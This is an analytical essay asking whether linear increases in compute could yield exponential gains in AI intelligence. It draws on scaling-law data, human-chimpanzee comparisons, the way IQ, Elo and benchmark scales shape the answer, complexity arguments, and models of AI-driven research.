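# Could a linear increase in computation yield an exponential rise in intelligence? The evidence from AI scaling and from chimpanzees and humans

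## The claim and the three ways of reading it

The returns to compute are the gains in ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets from more computing power. "Compute" means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (training compute) or to run it afterwards (inference compute). Developers have raised the training compute of their largest models by several orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, over the past decade, and much AI forecasting depends on how much ability the next increase will add. Some writers think a modest increase could take a machine from roughly human ability to well beyond it. The boldest form of this claim is that a linear increase in computation yields an exponential rise in intelligence.

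The best-known evidence comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages split only about seven million years ago. Yet only humans have developed mathematics, nuclear weapons and spacecraft. If such a small difference in brains accompanies such a large difference in achievement, a similar increase in computation might also make machines far more capable.

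That inference combines several questions: how ability depends on compute, how effects in the world depend on ability, and what happens when AI does the research that improves AI. A moon landing, for example, is an effect in the world, and it took a large society of people who could talk and write, not just a good brain. The claim that linear inputs yield exponential results is about the first question, and it must be stated more exactly before we can test it against evidence.

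### What an exponential return would mean

If we treat ability as a single number for now, logarithmic returns mean that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability. Under a power law, ability is proportional to compute raised to a fixed exponent, so each doubling of compute multiplies ability by the same factor. If the exponent is below 1, returns are sublinear and doubling compute less than doubles ability; if it is above 1, returns are superlinear. With exponential returns, adding a fixed amount of compute multiplies ability by the same factor each time.

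| How ability depends on compute | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: log₁₀(C) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sublinear power law: √C | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Proportional: C | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Superlinear power law: C^1.5 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Exponential: 2^C | 2 | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Between 10 and 100 units of compute, the superlinear power law gains a factor of 32, while the exponential gains a factor of about 10²⁷. At C = 100, one more unit, an increase of 1%, doubles ability. A defender of the exponential could suppose that ability doubles with every thousand units of compute instead of every one. That delays the rapid growth but doesn't prevent it, because the curve rises in the same way once C reaches many thousands.

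The word "exponential" also appears in arguments for the opposite conclusion. The engineer Adrian Bowyer (2017) guessed that general intelligence would prove "exponentially hard". On that assumption, a computer ten times smarter has to be about 22,000 (roughly e¹⁰) times bigger or faster. The resources needed grow exponentially with intelligence, so intelligence grows logarithmically with resources, as in the logarithmic row of the table. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, belongs on the same row because he wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

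To most people in AI, "power law" suggests diminishing returns. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, an essay on what such laws imply for forecasts, describes power-law scaling as "pretty bad" because a model with twice the parameters or twice the data does not perform twice as well. This is true when the exponent is below 1. Disproportionate gains from compute would require an exponent above 1, or something other than a power law.

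### Exponential, superlinear or threshold

The claim that a little more compute could bring much more intelligence can be read in three ways. On the exponential reading, ability is an exponential function of compute, as in the bottom row of the table. On the superlinear reading, ability follows a power law with an exponent above 1. On the threshold reading, no single formula has to hold throughout. Extra compute may bring little improvement for a long stretch, until a moderate increase pushes the system past a critical point and brings a disproportionately large gain.

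Writers usually cite the chimpanzee comparison in support of the threshold reading. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo gives the argument that humans became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with what came before, so AI systems may at some point begin to improve very fast too. The essay *My thoughts on takeoff speeds* also treats the transition from ape to human as the usual evidence for discontinuous progress.

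Comparing two species cannot show which reading is right, because a curve of each kind can fit any two points. Suppose, for illustration, that human ability is a thousand times a chimpanzee's on some scale, and that brain size stands in for compute. A power law with an exponent of 5 would then link a fourfold difference in brain size to that difference in ability, since 4⁵ is 1,024. An exponential or a jump would fit as well.

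Adding a third species helps a little. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a long debate about the pace of AI, includes rhesus monkeys in the comparison. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If the neuron figures are right, a fixed power law fits badly, because under it each quadrupling of neurons would multiply ability by the same factor. A threshold fits, but so does an exponential, because the second step adds more neurons than the first. Going from 1 unit to 4 adds three units, while going from 4 to 16 adds twelve.

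The critical point may also lie in the effects of the ability rather than in the ability itself. The same summary describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200, though ability grows by the same factor in both years. Someone who saw only the effects would report a sudden leap, and the effects are most of what anyone sees when comparing humans with chimpanzees.

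### Where the main writers stand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the chimpanzee comparison for years, but his most careful statement of it claims less than the slogan about exponential intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says that the fourfold difference in brain size "tells us very little", since most of what separates humans from chimpanzees is probably better algorithms. He does argue that human evolution counts against any model in which steady gains in cognition always require exponentially growing hardware, because it did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size. This is an argument against the logarithmic row of the table, but it doesn't establish the exponential row, since the square-root row is also consistent with it.

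At one point he describes the evolutionary curve as "linear or moderately superlinear", which sounds like the superlinear reading, but the input on that curve is the accumulated pressure of natural selection, not compute.

The same paper illustrates the threshold reading with a nuclear reactor. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite in layers. Its behaviour depended on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. The neutron level rose a little and then flattened out if k was below 1, but kept climbing if k was above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, so an addition of less than 2% separated a pile that levelled off from one that did not. The pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI design might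 likewise become able to improve itself without stopping just because somebody added computing power. He sees almost no way to put a probability on this. His example involves a far larger increase than Fermi's, with a well-resourced group running its AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power as before.

On the exponential and superlinear readings, the gains repeat, so doubling the compute again should bring another large return, whereas a system that has crossed a threshold may see no comparable gain from more compute. Yudkowsky raises this as an objection to his own argument. If the crucial change in human evolution was the ability to accumulate knowledge, it may have been a one-time gain, and we shouldn't expect each further enlargement of the brain to repeat it. He replies that humans may have only barely crossed the threshold, since machines could copy whole skills from one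 mind to another and people cannot.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy, makes the same comparison but explains it without a special ingredient. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humans use more compute than chimpanzees because their brains are more than three times as large and they have a longer childhood in which to train them. He likens this to a bigger AI model with a longer training run. If he is right, the human advantage in compute is larger than the ratio of brain sizes, so the gap in intelligence is somewhat less disproportionate to it. Shulman thinks other animals stopped short because the benefits of large brains and long childhoods didn't make up for the lower chance of survival.

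Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known critic of the inference from chimpanzees to machines. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will probably be gradual, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. It adds that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could greatly improve those skills. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so they have less reason to leave such easy improvements unmade.

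Others doubt that intelligence is a function of compute at all. In *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!*, the engineer Robert J. Marks (2018) included the idea of AI that evolves smarter AI in a list of the year's hype. He cited the software developer François Chollet, whose essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* denies that a single human brain could, on its own, design an intelligence greater than itself. Yudkowsky answered Chollet with the chimpanzee comparison (discussed in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might pass from human level to superintelligence, raises a milder doubt. It points out that giving brute-force search more compute fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, where progress came from better ways of searching. On that view, ability depends on both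 compute and algorithms, so it makes little sense to ask what compute yields without specifying the algorithm.

### Growth over time is a separate matter

Researchers who call AI progress exponential often mean that some measure of ability doubles at regular intervals of time. Compute has been growing exponentially too, so this trend alone can't show how ability changes with compute.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind estimate that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware improvements deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Together these have raised the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year for a decade. Algorithms also improve, so the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about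 a third each year. The three factors combine to 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the team rounds down to ten. At that pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. The estimate is loose, because errors in the three factors compound and one of the studies behind it puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would double the total.

How this growth affects ability depends on the returns, and the DeepMind report describes two cases. If returns diminish so that effective compute has to grow exponentially for ability to rise linearly, progress is slow. If new capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they grow exponentially. The team thinks a definitive answer is impossible for now and that the outcome could fall anywhere between the two cases.

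The table of functions shows why growth that is exponential in time is so easy to confuse with growth that is exponential in compute. If compute grows tenfold a year, the table's three columns also represent three successive years. The logarithmic row rises by one each year, while the square-root row grows by a factor of 3.2, the proportional row by 10 and the superlinear row by 32. The last three are all exponential in time, although returns to compute are diminishing in the square-root row, constant in the proportional row and increasing in the superlinear row. Only 2^C grows faster than every ordinary exponential function of time.

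Real figures follow the same pattern. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) has a section titled "The exponential growth of AI model capabilities". The growth it refers to is a doubling about every seven months in the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete. The paper also reports that training compute for leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. If those rates applied over the same years, each doubling of compute came with somewhat less than one doubling of ability on this measure. The return is lower still if better algorithms are counted as additional compute. Doubling every seven months is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, which is close to the square-root row for tenfold growth in effective compute.

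Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the reasoning exact in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume only that the time horizon is a smooth function of effective compute. Its growth rate must then equal the growth rate of effective compute multiplied by γ, the percentage rise in the time horizon for a 1% rise in effective compute. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. In their model, steady growth in compute also produces steady progress in algorithms, so γ must be constant, which makes the time horizon a power law in effective compute. If the time horizon had been exponential in compute, γ would have risen with compute and the trend would have bent sharply upwards even on a logarithmic chart, whereas logarithmic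 returns would have bent it downwards.

The derivation covers one measure over six years. It also assumes that compute for experiments, not the supply of researchers, sets the pace of progress in algorithms. This assumption rules out a loop in which AI systems speed up the research by doing it themselves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), works out mathematically how such a loop could make growth faster than exponential in time, even if each unit of effective compute added no more ability than it does now.

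## How the choice of scale changes the answer

A logarithm, power law or exponential can describe how ability depends on compute only if ability is expressed as a number. Compute is measured in arithmetic operations, but intelligence has no comparable unit, and the same AI systems can follow a straight line on one scale of intelligence and an exponential on another.

Scales differ in which comparisons they allow. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so 7 is above 6 and 6 is above 5, but the two steps needn't be the same size. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the steps are equal but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. We can say that something has doubled only on a ratio scale, such as length, which has equal steps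 and a true zero.

Exponential returns multiply ability, so the claim strictly needs a ratio scale. On an interval scale we could still check whether each added unit of compute brings a bigger gain than the one before, but on an ordinal scale we couldn't.

### IQ as a ranking

IQ is the scale most people know. Test makers typically give the test to a large sample of people, rank them by raw score, and adjust the gaps between scores to fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, classes this as a monotone and typically nonlinear transformation, which means that it preserves the order of the scores but typically not the relative distances between them. An IQ of 130 therefore shows that someone did better than about 98% of the sample, but not that they are 30% more intelligent than someone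 with an IQ of 100.

Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, argue that these scores are ordinal at best. A standard deviation describes how widely a group of people varies, and it isn't a unit like the kelvin. The gaps from 65 to 80 and from 100 to 115 are both 15 points, but they probably don't represent the same difference in ability.

Suppose four AI systems use 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of compute, and each outperforms the one before. If we score them 100, 110, 120 and 130, returns to compute look linear. If we score them 1, 2, 4 and 8, returns look exponential. If we score them 100, 150, 175 and 187.5, the systems seem to be approaching a ceiling. All three sets of scores rank the systems in the same order, so they are equally valid if the order is all we know.

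### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

Games give us a firmer measure than a ranking, because we can count wins. Chess players, both human and machine, have Elo ratings, which predict that a player rated d points above an opponent will win with odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. Each extra point multiplies the odds by the same factor, so Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength.

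*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher. The team behind IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had planned on a gain of 200 points. The figure for Go was 246. The table shows what the chess figure implies for a program facing an opponent with less compute.

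| Compute advantage | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

The last three columns describe the same games. In Elo, returns are logarithmic, since each tenfold increase adds 242 points. In odds, they follow a power law, since each tenfold increase multiplies the odds by about four. The share of points flattens out as it nears 100%.

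The exponent of the power law is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in computation divided by 400. For chess, that is 242/400, or about 0.6. Chess programmers usually quote the gain per doubling, which we divide by 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120. A gain of 50 points per doubling gives an exponent of about 0.4, and a gain of 70 gives about 0.6. Returns measured in odds are therefore sublinear, but they diminish much less severely than logarithmic returns would.

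Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvements require exponential growth in computing power, and they present this as a departure from economic theory, which usually assumes a power law. For the two games, the departure comes from measuring performance in Elo, because the same data follow a power law in odds. They also found that ten times the computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree. That result is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because the degree, unlike Elo, wasn't designed to fit a rating formula.

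The exponent also varies from game to game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained hundreds of copies of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, with different amounts of compute. In both Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength rose as compute to the power 0.55, then levelled off as the programs neared perfect play. In the game of Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Those are odds of 2 to 1, so strength is proportional to compute and the exponent is 1. Neumann and Gros estimate from the same data that the exponent is about 1.3, which would make returns superlinear. They don't know why Hex differs, but suggest that the type of game or the design of the neural network may be the reason.

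Measured by the odds of winning, returns to compute in games can be superlinear or sublinear, even for a single program. When the chess engine Houdini 3 played slower versions of itself, doubling its search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move added 303 Elo points, while doubling it from about 2 million to 4 million added 79. The odds therefore grew as compute to the power of about 2.5 in the first case and about 0.7 in the second. None of these results shows exponential growth.

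Odds aren't the single correct scale either. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that any cheap smartphone can now defeat a world chess champion. The difference between odds of a thousand to one and a million to one is worth almost nothing to someone who only wants to beat human players, but it may be worth a lot to someone who wants to beat other chess engines.

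### Putting many tests on one scale

Most of what AI systems do isn't a contest with a winner. Researchers instead give them benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and use item response theory to combine the results. This statistical method, common in educational testing, works rather like an Elo system in which people play against questions. From a record of who answered what, it estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, as *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) explains. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

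1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a, the discrimination, says how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. The result is a logistic curve, an S-shape that passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty. The odds of a correct answer are e^(a(θ − b)), so θ is a logarithmic scale for the same reason that Elo is.

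The logistic curve for a single question can't reveal the true scale of ability, because we can always stretch or squeeze the scale until that question's curve is logistic. Fitting many questions at once is a real test, since the same stretching has to work for all of them. But even a perfect fit doesn't determine a unique scale. If we call e^θ "ability" instead of θ, and rescale difficulty to match, the formula looks different but every prediction stays the same. Specialists have long treated the scale as adjustable. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found in six sets of test data that harder questions tended to have steeper curves, and showed that transforming the ability scale could remove this pattern.

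The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called stitching. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. Stitching links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both. The researchers fitted the logistic formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using each model's average score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions.

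The data don't fix the zero or the unit, so the team chose them, setting zero at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 35% to 46% higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version of Claude. The public index uses the same method but, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 only 15% higher. These percentages are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie its index to any outside quantity, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar scale to adjust the prices of AI services for quality, and notes that the arbitrary zero and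 unit don't affect its price index.

Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Within families of models that share training methods, tenfold more compute adds about 0.4 units on average. This support for logarithmic returns is not fully independent, even though they didn't put compute into the model. They chose the logistic formula partly because benchmark scores tend to follow S-shaped curves as compute grows, and researchers usually fit those curves against the logarithm of compute. If scores are logistic in log compute, a scale designed to make them logistic in capability will tend to make capability linear in log compute.

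The same paper also shows how measuring the same models by time horizon instead of capability score turns logarithmic returns to compute into a power law. Its scores predict time horizons fairly well, and each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. Combining this with the average gain in capability from compute makes the time horizon proportional to compute to the power of about 0.6. The calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of models.

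### Whether intelligence is the logarithm of compute

A stronger claim, made in 2026, is that the logarithm of effective compute is the natural scale for intelligence. It is based on the curves that models follow as they go from below 10% to above 90% on a benchmark. Effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, so each year on a chart of these curves corresponds to about one order of magnitude. The curves look roughly symmetrical on this scale, and most span between half an order of magnitude and two, with an average of about one. They would be lopsided and have very different widths if plotted against compute itself, so the logarithmic scale describes them more simply.

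On IQ tests built with item response theory, a person's chance of answering a given question correctly also follows a logistic curve, typically rising from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If the same rise takes one order of magnitude of effective compute for AI, that order of magnitude should be worth about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 900/50 = 18 orders of magnitude, or 18 years at the present rate if that rate could last that long. It would take 36 years at 25 points per order of magnitude, or 9 years at 100.

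The conversion between the two scales is the weak point, because two sets of data can both fit logistic curves without sharing a scale. A high jumper's chance of clearing the bar follows an S-shaped curve as the bar goes up, and so does a chess player's chance of winning as the opponent's rating goes up, but we couldn't use the widths of those curves to work out how many Elo points equal a centimetre. The width of a benchmark's curve also depends on how varied its questions are in difficulty. Designers often mix easy and hard questions so that a benchmark stays useful for longer, whereas the curve for a single IQ question isn't affected by any such mix.

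Measuring how many IQ points a tenfold increase in compute adds would require giving the same questions to people and to models trained with different amounts of compute. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which tests models on IQ questions intended to be absent from their training data, comes closest so far. The scores of leading models rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, each tenfold increase added 15 to 20 points. That is below the proposed range, and at that rate an IQ of 1,000 would take roughly another 45 to 60 tenfold increases. Defenders of the higher figure reply that AI skills are uneven, so a model's score on a whole test rises more slowly than its ability on individual questions. They may be right, but the gain per tenfold increase could still be anywhere from 15 to 100 points.

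It's also unclear what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. It is 60 standard deviations above the average, where a normal curve would put about one person in 10^784, so it can't be defined by ranking people. The argument also implies, oddly, that two people 50 IQ points apart differ by the equivalent of tenfold compute. Human brains differ in size by far less than that, so most of the difference would have to come from something like better algorithms.

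Critics object that benchmark curves get their shape from the way people choose tests. Researchers don't publish benchmarks that current models have already mastered, and they set the difficulty so that models won't master new ones too soon. On any test with a maximum score, gains must also shrink near the top. So the curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving.

This explains why there are S-shaped curves and perhaps why they last as long as they do, but not why compute should enter as a logarithm. Fogelson and colleagues offer a reason that doesn't depend on the choice of tests. Suppose a model must produce T words in a row to answer a question, and gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of answering correctly is p^T. Its loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text, is roughly −ln(p), and loss falls as a power of compute. Accuracy then equals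 e^(−T·A·C^(−α)), where C is compute and A and α are constants. This traces an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve, called a Gompertz function, resembles the logistic curve but is lopsided. If they are right, there is a real reason to use the logarithm, but the symmetry that was supposed to single it out is only approximate.

Their model also lets us measure progress by the length of task an AI can complete. When errors are rare, the error rate is proportional to loss, and halving it takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that fails 1% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5% of the time has an even chance of completing about 138. Raising the success rate at each step by half a percentage point, from 99% to 99.5%, therefore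 doubles the length of task the AI can complete.

### From intelligence to value

In *Three Observations*, Altman says that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources. His third observation is that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Together, these claims don't imply that value grows exponentially or faster with compute.

Suppose that intelligence is the logarithm of compute, I = ln(C). If value were exponential in intelligence, it would equal e^(kI) for some positive constant k. Because the exponential undoes the logarithm, this simplifies to C^k, a power law in compute. Returns to compute would be sublinear if k were below 1 and superlinear if k were above 1.

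If intelligence (I) is the natural logarithm of compute (C), then a value function of e^(I²), which is super-exponential in intelligence, equals C^(ln C). The exponent rises with compute, so this function eventually outgrows every fixed power of C. It still grows more slowly than an exponential in compute, because (ln C)² grows much more slowly than C. For value to be exponential in compute, it must be doubly exponential in intelligence, as in e^(e^I), which equals e^C.

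| Value as a function of intelligence | In terms of compute | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(I/2) | √C | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| e^(2I) | C² | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| e^(I²) | C^(ln C) | 200 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| e^(e^I) | e^C | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |

The third row isn't exponential, though it grows fast enough to be mistaken for one. One more unit of compute raises value by about 10% when C is 100 but by only 1.4% when C is 1,000. In the last row, which is exponential, one more unit always multiplies value by 2.7.

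Altman concludes from his third observation that he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. Whether this follows depends on how value grows with compute. If compute has a fixed price and value is proportional to √C, spending eventually exceeds value. If value is proportional to C², larger investments return more per dollar than smaller ones. Falling compute prices would help in either case. Altman gives no measurements that show which relationship holds, and he runs a company that needs investors to pay for compute.

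His two claims also depend on each other. If we had defined intelligence as C instead of ln(C), the value in the second row would be the square of intelligence, not an exponential function of it. The relationship between compute and value would be the same. Changing the scale of intelligence only moves the curvature between two relationships, the one between compute and intelligence and the one between intelligence and value. This is a good reason to measure returns in something with units of its own, such as money. Fogelson and colleagues consider the revenue that AI systems earn an especially important measure of capability, and they want more research on how it rises with investment in compute.

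### If intelligence is not one quantity

All these scales give each system a single number, and a common objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, wrote that it didn't measure intelligence but gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, interprets this to mean that people can be ranked even though the differences between them vary in kind. In his comparison, one prison might be more secure than another because it has higher walls, and a third more secure still because it has better guards, but the two differences have no unit in common. If intelligence is like this, better tests won't make it a quantity, and an "exponential rise in intelligence" has no exact meaning.

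A single number summarises the abilities of current AI models fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method of Ho and colleagues accounts for about 80% of the variation in results. It misses some differences between developers. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that he named "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. But these models are built in similar ways for similar purposes, and a single number may not work for comparing a chimpanzee, a person and a language model.

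In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept most of the objection. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that more hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring more power. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between machines and humans.

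We can rank two species by intelligence without a scale. If one can do nearly everything that matters better than the other, it comes out ahead however we weigh the separate skills. But the exponential and superlinear readings also need the size of the gap, because they claim it is out of proportion to the difference in compute, and a ranking doesn't give us that. The threshold reading depends less on the scale, because a true jump remains a jump on any scale that stretches or squeezes ability continuously, while a smooth curve can look steep on one such scale and gentle on another.

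## Mathematical arguments about the returns to computation

The choice of scale affects how we describe the returns to compute, but it doesn't explain why they should be large or small. One reason to expect small returns is that many computational problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even an enormous increase in computing power lets us solve only slightly larger ones.

### The complexity argument

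Suppose a company is choosing which of n projects to fund, and the projects interact in such complicated ways that it has to check every combination. Each project is either in or out, so there are 2^n combinations. A computer that can check about a trillion combinations (2^40) in the time available can handle 40 projects. A computer twice as fast can handle 41, because each extra project doubles the number of combinations. A thousand times the compute raises the limit to about 50 projects, and a million times to about 60. If we measure ability by the size of problem a machine can solve, the returns to compute in this example are logarithmic.

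Computational complexity theory is the study of how much more work a problem takes as it gets bigger. For many problems in planning, scheduling and logic, nobody has found a method that keeps the work from growing exponentially in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If intelligence consists largely of solving such problems, more compute won't increase it much.

Yudkowsky, who argues for the opposite conclusion, described this case as an "intelligence fizzle". An AI that spends an amount of work w on improving itself gets a return of log(w). If it adds that return to the work it does next, the new return is log(w + log(w)). With w at a million, the first return is 13.8 and the second is larger by only about 0.00001. In his scenario, engineers can build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of these machines achieve only logarithmically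 more than one. Faster chips achieve so little that it isn't worth building factories to make them. Yudkowsky rejects the fizzle mainly because of how the human brain evolved.

A January 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes a similar argument based on computer chess. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, even though computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing AI is like playing chess, exponentially more intelligent designers will make only linear progress. The post calls this very plausible and says that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain why AI design would be different.

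The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because Elo is a logarithmic scale. The funding problem doesn't have this weakness because the number of projects is a count.

### Which replies rebut the argument

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects the main replies. According to several of them, intelligent behaviour doesn't require an exponential search. The theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people rarely face the worst case or need an exact answer. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, even though the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, far too many to check one by one. For 1.9 million cities, they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Closing that gap could take a vast amount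 of compute, but a delivery company wouldn't need to close it. Perfect play in Go is similarly intractable, but machines still beat every human player because they only have to play better than their opponents.

The argument also fails if algorithms improve enough. In the funding problem, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n raises the limit from 40 projects to 80, but doubling the compute still adds only two more, so returns stay logarithmic. With an algorithm that takes n² steps, the same computer could handle about a million projects, and the limit would follow a power law in compute with an exponent of ½, so doubling the compute would raise it by 41%.

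More generally, an algorithm that takes n^k steps gives a power law with an exponent of 1/k. The exponent can't exceed 1 if the algorithm has to read all of its input, because reading n items takes at least n steps. Some tasks have exponential returns, such as finding a name in an alphabetical list. A computer can check the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, so one extra step is enough for a list twice as long. But somebody has to sort the list first, and that takes more than n steps. Complexity theory therefore allows returns far better than logarithmic, but it gives little support to the claim that they are exponential.

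Other replies only limit the argument. Complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and how efficiently the code uses the hardware. Gwern notes that specialised chips and careful programming can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful AI could also acquire more computers. But when the work grows as 2^n, the returns are still logarithmic, and a millionfold gain adds only 20 projects.

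Gwern also argues that a small advantage can decide a contest. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and in 2016 the program Komodo was rated 3358. With that gap, Komodo would be expected to score about 94% of the points against Carlsen. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. On this argument, AI could be important even if returns to compute are poor. But the argument is about the effects of ability, so it can't show that ability itself rises quickly with compute.

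### What changes when AI does the research

The complexity argument is harder to apply to designing AI. Gwern's essay answers the writer Ramez Naam, who supposed that making a mind n times as intelligent takes n² times the effort. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a machine √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could do better just by copying itself. A more useful question is how fast improvements accumulate when each better machine joins the research.

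Suppose AI does all the research, and let I be its ability. Growth then depends on how the rate of improvement rises with I. In each row of the table, I starts at 1 and initially rises by one unit a year.

| Rate of improvement | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000 | Growth over a long time T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + ln(I) | 3.8 | 23 | about 150 | about T log T |
| √I | 4.3 | 18 | 61 | about T² |
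| I | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | exponential |
| I^1.5 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.94 | hyperbolic: infinite at 2 years |

The first row is the case Princeton CITP had in mind. If the rate of improvement is proportional to log(I), ability grows roughly as T log T, only a little faster than a straight line. If ability is measured by the odds of winning instead of Elo, the chess results suggest the rate would be proportional to about I^0.6, and ability would grow as T^2.5. That is much faster but still slower than exponential growth, so the post's conclusion still partly holds.

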